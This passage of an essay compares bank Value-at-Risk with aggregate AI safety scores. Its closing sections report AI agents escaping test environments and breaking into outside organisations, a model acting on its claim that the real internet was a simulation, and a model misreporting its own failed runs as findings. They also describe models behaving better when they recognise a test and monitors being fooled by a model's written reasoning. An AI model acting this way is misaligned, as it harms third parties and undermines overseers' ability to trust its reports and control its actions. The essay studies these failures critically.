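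Gross positions were useful because several firms' risk measures showed no risk for a common trade. In a "negative basis trade", a firm buys a company's bond and protection against the company's default, and earns a profit if the bond pays more than the protection costs. The measures assumed that any loss on the bond would be matched by a gain on the protection. If a firm holds $10 billion of each, and the bonds lose 3% while the protection gains only 2%, it loses $100 million. As at UBS, only a report of gross positions would show the $10 billion. Several firms told the supervisors that they had found it useful to return to simple notional limits during the turmoil.

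The better performers also valued their holdings more carefully. Some made their traders sell part of a holding to find out what buyers would pay, and used the resulting prices in their VaR models. Other firms kept valuing super senior tranches at or near face value. This hid losses and also kept VaR low, because a price that never moves has no volatility.

When firms recalculated VaR with data from the turmoil, most got a figure 30% to 80% higher, and at least one got a figure at least 200% higher. Firms reported between two and 16 exceptions for the third quarter of 2007. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so an accurate model should produce about three exceptions at 95% confidence and fewer than one at 99%. Two exceptions could be bad luck, but 16 are far too many at either level. One firm preferred a 95% VaR with frequently updated volatility because it produced more exceptions, each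 of which gave managers a reason to ask questions.

Stress tests roughly matched what happened at some firms, but at others credit spreads rose further, and for longer, than the tests had assumed. Some risk managers, including those at UBS, had also struggled to get executives to take severe scenarios seriously.

Warnings came up to a year earlier at some firms than at others. Senior managers at nearly all the firms were discussing the growing risks by the first half of 2007, but staff at some firms had raised them in the summer of 2006, when selling or hedging was still cheap. Elsewhere, layers of management delayed or distorted the information on its way up. Some of the more successful firms also shared information between businesses, using what their consumer lending businesses knew about rising defaults to decide how many mortgage securities their CDO desks should hold.

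These findings are supervisors' judgements about a small group of unnamed firms, made when they already knew which ones had lost money, and it is easy to find good management at a firm that has done well. The Senior Supervisors Group warned that it had finished the analysis before the turmoil ended, so a firm could count as a good performer in the comparison and still get into serious trouble in 2008. JPMorgan's losses in 2012 are also a reason to doubt that using many measures is enough to prevent large losses. The firms that did well in 2007 may have had many measures because their managers wanted to know about problems, and that attitude may have protected them more than the measures did.

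### Goldman Sachs in 2006 and 2007

Goldman Sachs's review of December 2006, which followed ten straight days of losses on mortgages, is an example of such an attitude. The losses were a weak signal by themselves. A bank with 50 trading desks, each as likely to lose money as to make it on any given day, should expect about six runs of ten or more losing days every year by chance. The bank learned more from the meeting that followed, where, according to Nocera, traders said that the market felt as if it would get worse.

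VaR had a more direct effect the next year. As mortgage prices became more volatile, the VaR of Goldman's mortgage trades soared, and top executives demanded that the traders cut their risk by as much as 50%, according to a press account quoted by Salmon, in *VaR*. One trader objected that the price was wrong for closing the positions, but was overruled. In July the executives called another meeting to demand further cuts, although the bank was making large profits at the time, including on these trades. Lehman's executives, by contrast, raised their limit that year to accommodate the bank's positions.

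Viniar, Goldman's chief financial officer, thought VaR worked best for assets that were easy to sell and had a long price history. He told Nocera about a mortgage trade whose VaR had risen from $1 million to $6 million within a week. He thought anyone who said the trade's risk had not changed was wrong. This is a good argument for watching changes in VaR, even when its level is doubtful. But journalists told Goldman's story because the bank had escaped the losses, so it is no more representative than UBS's.

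### How accurate reported VaR has been

Statistical studies avoid this problem by counting exceptions at every bank in a sample. *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001; journal version 2002) was the first to use banks' own daily figures. It compared the 99% VaR of six large American banks with their trading results from January 1998 to March 2000.

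VaR was usually too high. Over about 500 trading days, each bank should have had about five exceptions, but only one had more than three. At four of the banks, average VaR was between 1.6 and more than three times the loss actually exceeded on 1% of days. But the exceptions that did occur were large, and almost all came between August and October 1998, after Russia's default. At two banks, losses on exception days exceeded VaR by an average of more than two standard deviations of daily results. Losses that large would almost never happen if results were normally distributed.

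Berkowitz and O'Brien also tested a much simpler method, called GARCH, which forecasts volatility from a bank's past profits and losses and reacts quickly to recent ones. It used no information about the bank's current positions. Its exceptions still averaged about 1% of days, as they should, and its largest excess losses were about the same size as those of the banks' models, although its VaR was generally lower. Banks still needed their own models for other purposes, because a GARCH model cannot show which positions are causing the risk.

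Canadian banks were even more cautious. Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, took daily figures for the country's six largest commercial banks from their annual reports. Accurate 99% models would have produced about 74 exceptions over the 7,354 trading days, but the banks had only two. The researchers estimated that the banks overstated their risk by 19% to 79%, and attributed this to extreme caution and a tendency to underestimate how far risks in different businesses offset each other.

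Some of this apparent caution may have come from how banks ran the test. Frésard and Pérignon (2010) found that most banks checked VaR against results that included fees, commissions and profits from trading during the day, none of which VaR covers. Suppose a bank's positions have a daily standard deviation of $10 million and it also earns $5 million a day in fees. The correct 99% VaR is $23.3 million, but the bank's total loss will exceed that on only about 0.2% of days. If a faulty model gives $18.6 million, which is 20% too low, total losses will exceed the figure on about 0.9% of days. Because losses should exceed a 99% VaR on 1% of days, this test makes the faulty model look almost perfectly accurate and the correct one look too cautious.

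O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, found that VaR at five large American banks went from too high to too low in the financial crisis. They studied daily figures that the banks had given to the Federal Reserve. Before June 2007 the banks had hardly any exceptions, and their average VaR was about twice what it needed to be. After that date, losses exceeded the 99% VaR on 2.7% to 4% of days at three of the banks, and on 5% and 10% of days at the other two. The worst bank had the equivalent of about 25 exceptions a year, when a 99% VaR should produce two or three.

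The models took months to adjust to changes in volatility that happened within days. The banks used between one and five years of past data, with an average of about three, and their data were typically about a month out of date. For the earlier $1 billion portfolio whose volatility quadruples, a historical simulation with a three-year window would give a VaR of only about $24 million after three months. This is roughly half the correct figure, and losses would exceed it on about 12% of days.

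VaR was still informative at some banks. Before the crisis, it tended to be higher when the next day's profit or loss was large. This remained true during the crisis at the three banks with fewer exceptions, but at the other two VaR had no significant predictive power. GARCH again produced fewer exceptions during the crisis, and they did not cluster, but it overreacted to large single-day losses.

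A larger sample has the same pattern. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected quarterly figures from 16 commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe. An accurate 99% VaR should produce about 0.63 exceptions a quarter.

| Period | Average exceptions per bank per quarter |
|---|---|
| 2002–2006 | 0.09 |
| 2007–2009 | 1.52 |
| 2010–2013 | 0.15 |
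| Whole period | 0.54 |

The average for the whole period looks excellent, but it combines years when VaR was far too high with years when it was far too low. The same happened in O'Brien and Szerszen's sample, where four of the five banks had about the right number of exceptions over the full period. Averages also hide differences between banks. UBS had exceptions on 25 days in its worst quarter, about two trading days in every five.

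*An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (O'Brien and Szerszeń, 2017) found that VaR at large American banks became too high again after the crisis. None of these studies is recent enough to cover the market turmoil of 2020 or the years 2024 to 2026. They do show that a director who followed VaR through several calm years would rarely have seen a loss exceed it, and could easily have come to think of it as a maximum.

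### Whether banks understate VaR when capital is short

Slow models can explain much of this record, but banks also had a reason to report a low figure. Under the 1996 rules, a bank's capital charge was usually three times its VaR, rising to four times if it had ten or more exceptions in a year. If a bank's correct VaR is $100 million, its charge is $300 million. If it reports $75 million, the charge falls to $225 million. With normally distributed results, it should then expect about ten exceptions a year, and the highest multiplier would bring its charge back to $300 million. The bank would have saved $75 million of capital in the meantime, with no added penalty under the formula. The main deterrent would be that its supervisor could demand a better model.

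Begley and colleagues calculated that the VaR-based charge averaged $1.67 billion per bank in 2008, or about half of what the banks paid in dividends that year.

The researchers looked for understatement by testing whether banks had more exceptions after their equity capital fell. Exceptions are a better sign than VaR, because a bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR and still have an exception on only one day in a hundred. They compared each bank with its own average and allowed for shocks that hit all banks in the same quarter. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had on average 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, which is more than twice the usual number. The effect was stronger at banks with large trading businesses, after a fall in the bank's share price, and when the whole financial system was under stress.

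A bank that was badly prepared for the crisis could have lost capital and had a poor VaR model at the same time, without anyone deliberately understating risk. To test for this, Begley and colleagues used the supervisors' traffic-light zones. A bank with four exceptions in the past year has a strong reason to avoid a fifth, which would bring closer scrutiny and possibly a higher capital charge. A bank with five already faces much of that penalty, so it has less reason to avoid another. Banks just above the line between four and five had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it.

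This is suggestive, but exceptions cluster, so even an honest bank that has just had five or six is likely to have more soon. Clustering should produce a gradual increase rather than a sudden jump at five, so the size of the jump favours the researchers' explanation. They also found that reported VaR followed past market volatility less closely when capital was low, as one would expect if banks were choosing convenient volatility settings. But the main sample had only 16 banks, and most of the exceptions came from a single crisis. Such data also cannot show what anyone intended, as JPMorgan's e-mails did in 2012.

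Research on lending supports the same conclusion with a cleaner comparison, because banks that jointly make a syndicated loan each estimate the risk of the same borrower. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found that banks with less capital reported lower risk for these shared loans. Their study concerns credit risk, though, and direct evidence on market risk remains scarce. *Banks Next Top Model* (2022) describes the empirical studies of the subject as few and cites only two, one of them by Begley and colleagues.

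The most worrying of these results for a board is that a bank's VaR appears to be least reliable when its capital is low, which is when directors most need an accurate figure.

### Stronger risk departments

An independent risk department ought to help if managers are tempted to report low figures. The best-known test is Ellul and Yerramilli's 2013 study of American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. They scored the strength and independence of each company's risk department, using measures such as the chief risk officer's status and pay and the experience of the board's risk committee. Companies with higher scores before the crisis had smaller extreme share-price losses during it. Between 1995 and 2010, a higher score in one year was also associated with lower tail risk in the next.

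This fits the cases of JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which long had no chief risk officer, and Lehman, whose executives overruled theirs. Cause and effect are harder to establish, because cautious directors may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous investments. A risk officer's pay and rank are also only rough signs of influence. The index is itself a summary figure, so it cannot show which part of a strong risk function helps most.

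### Whether a risk figure makes people feel safer

Critics of VaR often say that it gives false comfort. Counts of exceptions cannot test this claim because it is about what people believe. Readers who take VaR for the largest possible loss can be misled even when the figure is accurate, and an inaccurate figure does no harm if its readers distrust it.

An experiment could test whether a VaR figure gives directors false comfort. Researchers could give experienced directors the same portfolio to oversee, show a VaR figure to half of them at random, and compare how much risk each group accepted and how large a loss it thought possible. A third group could see VaR together with a stress test. There is very little experimental evidence of this kind, and the evidence for false comfort usually comes from interviews and from investigations after a failure.

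Nocera wrote that boards heard a VaR figure once or twice a year and thought it sounded good. A former risk manager told him, "People like to have one number they can believe in." Christopher Donohue, who ran research at the Global Association of Risk Professionals, worried that people read too much into VaR because it is a dollar amount. He paid more attention to whether it was rising or falling. These people knew the business well, but they were giving their impressions of what others thought, soon after a disaster.

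In the same article, Aaron Brown, the former Morgan Stanley risk manager, offered a rival explanation. He said that risk measures had been getting worse in the two years before the crisis, and that firms took more risk anyway because profits, bonuses and competition all gave them reason to. On this account, executives ignored worsening figures rather than being deceived by reassuring ones. Lehman's rising risk appetite figure fits Brown's account better than UBS's low VaR does.

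A fair test would also need to consider what people would use in place of VaR. Till Guldimann, who led the team that developed it at J.P. Morgan, recalled that he used to decide whether a trader deserved a higher limit by asking around whether the trader was "a good guy" and knew what he was doing. Once the bank expressed its limits in VaR, he could compare a trader's profits with the risks behind them. A director without a VaR figure might have been more cautious, or might have trusted whoever was presenting.

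## How AI safety results are combined into single scores

Directors, customers and regulators who have to judge an AI model also want a short summary, because the safety report on one model can run to 200 pages. In 2026 they could consult three kinds of aggregate AI safety score: grades for whole companies, grades for individual models, and summary scores that developers publish about their own models.

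Whoever builds an aggregate AI safety score has to decide how much each failure counts, because a chatbot answer that defames someone and one that helps a terrorist make a weapon have no common unit. Banks don't have this problem with VaR, since they can express the risks of both bonds and currencies as possible losses in dollars.

### A grade for a company: the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on how responsibly they develop and release their models. The institute, a non-profit organisation that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index twice a year. The July 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six domains:

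| Domain | Indicators | Examples of what they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release |
| Current Harms | 9 | Results on safety benchmarks (standard sets of tests), privacy, serious incidents, military use |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | How the company identifies, measures and reduces risks, and who is responsible |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans for controlling very advanced AI, safety research |
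| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection for whistleblowers |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Published rules for models' behaviour, incident reports, positions on regulation |

The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, press reports, benchmark results and a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Much of this evidence is therefore what the companies chose to publish. The staff then gave the evidence to seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI.

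The experts graded each company from A+ to F in the domains they knew best. They judged companies against a fixed standard rather than against each other, so in principle all nine could fail. The institute set no weights for the indicators within a domain, so an expert grading Current Harms, for example, could give a company's record of serious incidents far more weight than its benchmark results.

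A grade of A counts as 4.0, B as 3.0, C as 2.0, D as 1.0 and F as 0, and a plus or minus adds or subtracts 0.3. The institute averages the experts' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores. If three experts give a company a B, a C and a D, its domain score is 2.0, the same as if all three had given it a C. Readers cannot tell these two cases apart because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

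Each domain makes up one-sixth of the overall score, no matter how many indicators it has. If the experts weighted the indicators within each domain equally, each of the four existential safety indicators would make up about 4.2% of the total, and each of the ten information sharing indicators about 1.7%.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Best domain grade | Worst domain grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
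| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | C- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | D- | F |

The institute evidently rounds scores down to a grade. Anthropic received a C+ (2.3) although its score of 2.66 is closer to a B- (2.7), and xAI failed with 0.65 because a D- requires 0.7. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02, so scoring 0.12 higher in a single domain would have earned it that grade. One passage of the report nevertheless lists OpenAI's grade as a C+.

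Anthropic's overall grade was C+, but it received that grade in only one domain, Risk Assessment. It did much better in Information Sharing and much worse in Existential Safety, where no company scored above a D+.

The full report is at least 120 pages long. The Future of Life Institute also publishes a two-page version with the grades on the first page, and says the index should help policymakers and the public distinguish real safety measures from empty promises. Many people will see only a news story. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) gave the leading companies' overall grades and the main changes in rank. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), a trade-press article for business readers, gave the leaders' decimal scores and added that the scores are not a certification of how safely individual models perform.

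### A grade for a model: AILuminate

AILuminate comes closer to testing the product itself by measuring how often a chatbot gives an unacceptable answer. MLCommons, which develops standard tests for AI systems, launched it in December 2024. The first version tests twelve categories of hazard: violent crime, non-violent crime, sex-related crime, child sexual exploitation, weapons of mass destruction, suicide and self-harm, hate, defamation, privacy, intellectual property, sexual content and specialised advice (such as medical or legal).

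MLCommons wrote more than 24,000 test prompts for this version. It published 12,000 for developers to practise on and kept another 12,000 private for the official test, according to MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI*. Each test is one prompt and one response, so the benchmark leaves out hazards that need a longer conversation, which MLCommons says include bias.

A group of AI models that MLCommons tuned for this task decides whether each response violates a written standard, and no human reads all the responses. MLCommons then calculates the percentage of responses that violate the standard and compares it with the percentage for a reference system.

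According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, the reference is a composite of the two models that do best on the benchmark among open-weight models (those anyone can download) with fewer than 15 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Models of this size are small by current standards.

The scale has five grades. The last column assumes, for illustration, that the reference system violates the standard on 2% of 12,000 prompts, or 240 times:

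| Grade | Rule | Violating responses out of 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference | More than 720 |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference | 361 to 720 |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference | 120 to 360 |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times the reference | 12 to 119 |
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% of responses | Fewer than 12 |

Only "Excellent" has an absolute target, while the other grades depend on how the reference system performs. MLCommons describes "Good" as a competitive level of safety given the present state of the art. In the example, a chatbot could give 360 unacceptable answers and still be "Good". If the reference system had violated the standard on 4% of prompts instead of 2%, the limit would have been 720.

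The overall grade depends on a percentage of responses, so each violation counts the same, whether it concerns defamation or weapons. A category with more prompts probably also has more influence on the result. MLCommons publishes a separate grade for each hazard, so a reader can check whether a system with a good overall grade did poorly in any category.

AILuminate has since grown into a family of benchmarks, with safety tests in English, French and Chinese, and separate tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* puts the total at 59,624 prompts, 477 images and 109 models tested.

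MLCommons intends the AILuminate results for developers, buyers, standards organisations and governments. Its *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* calls the overall grade a "clear, actionable summary" but tells readers not to rely solely on the benchmark and to check a seller's claims and outside assessments.

### A developer's own summary: the system card

Developers usually publish a safety report, called a system card, with each important new model. Anthropic's cards for its Claude models include an "automated behavioral audit". One AI model, the investigator, tests the new model in simulated conversations and tasks. A second, the judge, scores the transcripts from 1 to 10 for several kinds of bad behaviour, including a general category called misaligned behaviour. Anthropic reports the average scores, and lower is better.

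In April 2026 Anthropic published its card for a model called Claude Mythos Preview. A graph on page 75 compares the model's average scores with those of earlier Claude models. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of the card, gives these approximate values from the graph:

| Behaviour | Claude Mythos Preview (1 to 10, lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Misaligned behaviour | 1.4 |
| Cooperation with misuse | 1.05 |
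| Compliance with deception | 1.03 |

The new model had the best score on all three. An executive looking at the graph would correctly see low scores and an improvement on earlier models, but an average of 1.4 can come from very different sets of transcripts. If 60 transcripts out of 100 score 1 and 40 score 2, the average is 1.4 and nothing serious has happened. If 95 score 1 and five score 9, the average is also 1.4, but the model has behaved very badly five times. Similarly, the two portfolios had the same VaR but very different worst losses.

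The rate of serious cases would separate these two models, at 0% and 5%. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic reported results this way in one part of its November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for examining the model's internal workings reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge again gave a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher meant that a given internal state was connected to something the model did. Anthropic published the share of transcripts that scored 6 or higher.

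One of these states was evaluation awareness, in which the model treats a situation as a test and this affects a substantive choice. The rate was 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. However, a rate depends on the cut-off, and a transcript that scores 5 counts the same as one that scores 1.

Anthropic condenses the audit further in the text of its cards. A June 2026 card has separate sections on harmful behaviour and cooperation with misuse, inappropriate refusals to cooperate, and misleading users. In the executive summary of its July card, Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its "most aligned model to date" on the audit. In September, it described Mythos 5.1 as "a slight regression on overall misaligned behavior" compared with Opus 5. Someone who reads only these summaries learns which model did better, but not by how much or in what way.

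A customer may read only the launch announcement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) covers safety and alignment in one section, after the sections on performance, coding, cybersecurity and science. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

Anthropic also rates the risk from misaligned behaviour in a word or two. It raised the rating from "very low" to "low" with the September model and kept it there in November. No formula connects the test results to the rating. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these cards at length, agreed with the November rating but objected to another decision about the model's risks. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides on its risk categories by "vibes", usually with good results. He also wanted to know what result would have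 led the company to a different conclusion about biological threats.

The developer chooses the tests, runs them and writes the summary. An AI model does the scoring, which could bias the results towards models like itself. Anthropic checked for this in the Mythos Preview audit by using two different investigators, and the trends were consistent. Readers can't use the scores to compare Claude with a competitor's model unless that model has taken the same tests.

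OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a safety overview, followed by separate assessments of the model's biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities. It rates how dangerous each capability is, using levels such as "High" and "Critical", but each rating still summarises many tests.

### What averaging does to the results

Suppose two models take 100 tests in each of ten hazard categories. Model A passes 99% in nine categories and 70% in the tenth. Model B passes 96% in all ten. Their averages are:

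- **Model A:** (9 × 99 + 70) ÷ 10 = 96.1%
- **Model B:** (10 × 96) ÷ 10 = 96.0%

Model A ranks higher than Model B because it fails 39 tests and B fails 40. But 30 of A's failures are in the tenth category, where B fails only four. If that category covers advice on making weapons, most people would consider B much safer.

The ranking also depends on the weights. If the tenth category has weight *w* and the others share the rest equally, A's average is 99 − 29*w*. With equal weights, *w* is 0.1 and A averages 96.1%, but A falls behind B once *w* exceeds about 0.103. That is a very small change, and a test designer could easily justify a larger one.

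With 1,000 tests for each model, the standard error of the difference between the averages is about 0.8 percentage points, so A's lead of 0.1 points could easily be due to chance. The gap of 26 points in the tenth category, which the average hides, has a standard error of about 5 points and is almost certainly real.

Other ways of combining the same results give different rankings:

| Method | Model A | Model B | Higher score |
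|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 96.1% | 96.0% | A |
| Median category | 99% | 96% | A |
| Geometric mean | 95.6% | 96.0% | B |
| Worst category | 70% | 96% | B |

The geometric mean multiplies the ten pass rates and takes the tenth root, which penalises uneven results. Reporting only the worst category's pass rate gives the clearest warning about model A but ignores the other nine categories. By that measure, a model that passed 71% of tests in every category would rank above A, although it would fail 290 tests instead of 39. Statistics cannot determine how far good results in one area should make up for bad results in another, so the test designer has to decide.

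### Two models with nearly the same index score

Two AI models with similar composite scores can differ in practice. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, measured one such difference that its Epoch Capabilities Index did not show. The index combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale, and it measures what models can do rather than how safe they are.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it later that month. Epoch also tested both models and four others on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and Astra 65%. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

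Epoch introduced these tests in October with 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Its staff graded the work by the standards they apply to colleagues. A model's score is the share of items on the grading list that its work satisfies (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch could hand over a task to a model that scored 100% on it.

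GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, also scored 65% in that first round. If the two rounds are comparable, OpenAI's newer model scored higher than its predecessor on the capability index but did no better at Epoch's work.

The index and the tasks probably give different results because they test different skills. Benchmarks tend to use questions that are easy to mark, as Hong and colleagues pointed out, and developers sometimes train their models to do well on them. At Epoch, models did better at well-defined work such as coding than at work that required judgement. The evidence is limited because there were few tasks and Epoch both designed and graded them. Another employer might find a smaller gap, or one in the opposite direction.

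A task score is also a composite, and it can hide how serious a mistake is. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. A researcher who did this would have to redo the work, but the number of points lost depends on how many grading items cover the mistake. Hong and colleagues warned that a score of 65% may partly reflect success on the easier items.

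Breaking the capability index into parts can also reveal differences between models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166, two points above Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, GPT-6 Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. A company choosing a model to write software would have done better to look at the software engineering scores.

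### Why people want a single score

Buyers need a way to compare products from different companies. When MLCommons launched AILuminate, its president, Peter Mattson, said that businesses were putting AI into their products without any standard way to evaluate its safety. He argued in insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) that AI models need industry-standard tests like those for cars and planes. A common test also makes it harder for each developer to publish only its own model's favorable results.

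A single score is quick to read, which matters to a purchasing manager choosing among ten models or a legislator with one briefing on AI that month. Few of them would read ten system cards, so it is fair to compare the score, like VaR, with what they would otherwise use, such as the company's reputation or its sales presentation.

The Future of Life Institute also wants to put pressure on companies. It argues that competition may reward profit over safety, and that public grades can counteract this by damaging the reputation of companies that score badly. A ranking suits this purpose better than a long list of findings, because journalists can report which company came last.

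There is only weak evidence that companies respond to the ranking. Five companies answered the institute's survey for the winter 2025 edition, which Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, called "a win for transparency". Five answered again in 2026, but xAI, which had taken part before, did not. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework, though approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union may have been the main reason. Over the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, three of which were at the top of the ranking, all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous.

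## Do AI safety scores mislead the people who rely on them?

The safety results that developers published before the summer of 2026 gave little warning of that year's most serious incidents, and it is often unclear how well a safety test measures safety. There is less evidence that developers have changed a test to get a model past a limit. Very little is public about what directors or customers concluded from any score, so the argument that these scores mislead people relies mainly on the scores' known weaknesses, as the argument against VaR often did.

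### What developers reported before the incidents of 2026

Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 AI agents at OpenAI got out of their test environment and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Later that month Anthropic disclosed, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that Claude models had entered three organisations' systems without permission, and in August it found a fourth incident. All four Claude incidents happened during cybersecurity tests in which the models were supposed to have no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access.

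Anthropic's earlier results had been mostly reassuring, including an average of 1.4 out of 10 for misaligned behaviour in its April card for Claude Mythos Preview. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic described the model in the same card both as its best aligned so far and as the one with the greatest alignment-related risk.

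A newer AI model can behave better than an older one and still cause more harm. Suppose the older model misbehaves in one task out of 1,000 and does one unit of harm each time. The newer model misbehaves half as often, but it is more capable and people give it more freedom, so it does ten units of harm each time. On average, it causes five times as much harm per task. A behaviour score covers only how often and how badly a model misbehaves in tests, so readers have to find out separately how much damage it could do.

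The most worrying of Anthropic's incidents involved a later model, Claude Mythos 5. In its September assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It had described milder examples of the same behaviour in earlier system cards. Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials, and Claude Fable 5 had found excuses for fixing prices in a simulated business. A reader of the full cards would have known about the tendency, but not how severe it could become.

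These failures were extremely rare or quite common, depending on which runs are counted. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found seven runs of this severity, or one in 69 million. If a judge had given those seven runs a 10 and every other transcript a 1, the average would have been about 1.0000001. But most of those transcripts gave the model no opportunity to attack anyone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge with a live internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs. At that rate, ten runs would have about a 90% chance of showing the behavior at least once.

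So the choice of tests was more at fault than the averaging. Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that had no solution within the permitted area and mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet. Similarly, Lehman's stress tests left out commercial property. Publishing the worst category's result instead of the average would not have helped in either case.

Running the old tests more often would not have closed the gap either, although it does help with rare failures of a known kind. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 12,000 clean answers, the rate could be as high as one in 4,000. At that rate, a service that handles 10 million similar requests a day would produce 2,500 bad answers daily.

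The July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index gave no company more than a C+, so its readers had little reason to feel safe. But its grades cover whole companies, and readers could not have learned from a C for OpenAI that OpenAI's agents might break into another company.

### Whether safety tests measure safety

An accurate test can also measure the wrong thing. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues compared models' results on safety benchmarks with their general capability and found that many of the benchmarks largely tracked capability. A test of truthfulness, for example, partly tests knowledge. A developer can therefore report progress on safety simply by training a more capable model, just as a bank can report a lower VaR when markets calm.

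The tests that Anthropic built after the incidents seem less open to this objection. Mythos 5 was very capable but did unusually badly on tests of recklessness and of biased reasoning, meaning a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. An internal research model of roughly equal capability behaved better in its own incident. It identified the systems it was attacking as real, stopped, and later acknowledged its bias when researchers questioned it. If capability determined the results, the two models should have behaved alike. The comparison is weak, though, because the research model usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran the incident from earlier points, so its better behaviour may have been due to chance.

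Many companies have promised to add safeguards or stop if a model reaches a certain level of danger, and those promises depend on accurate tests. Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research, concluded in a call for research proposals that capability evaluations were "not on track" for this role. In September 2026, Anthropic described designing tests that represent how a model behaves in use as an open research problem.

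The graders can also be wrong. AI models do the grading in both AILuminate and Anthropic's automated audits, and a grader that reads a model's own explanation may accept it as true. When Anthropic checked whether its new automated monitors would have caught the incidents, the ones that read the model's written reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted its conclusion that the environment was simulated. JPMorgan's stop-loss thresholds had the same weakness, since they relied on losses that the traders reported.

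People made this mistake too. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because Claude had repeatedly referred to the internet as a simulation. After more analysis, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

### When a model recognises a test

The evaluation awareness that Anthropic found in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 could distort a comparison between models even if the test itself never changed. Suppose two models behave well whenever they recognise a test, but the later one recognises tests far more often:

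| | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions when it thinks the situation is real | 4% | 5% |
| Harmful actions when it recognises a test | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Share of tests it recognises | 20% | 80% |
| Harmful actions the tester measures | 3.3% | 1.4% |

The later model looks less than half as harmful, but it is the more dangerous of the two in real use.

VaR has no close equivalent, because share prices don't move differently on days when a bank is testing its model. But traders and clients can respond to a risk measure, as the client Archegos did with its bets against share indices.

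The incidents of 2026 complicate this worry, because a model that thinks it is in a simulation may behave worse. It may reason that an attack on a simulated company harms nobody. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the test may overstate the danger they pose in real use.

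A tester cannot just take the model's word for it, though. While attacking real systems, Mythos 5 also wrote that it was in a simulation. When researchers edited the transcript to make it more obvious that the model was on the real internet, its behaviour hardly changed until they gave it unambiguous proof. It was also more willing to admit that it might have done harm when they told it that no outside observer would see the answer.

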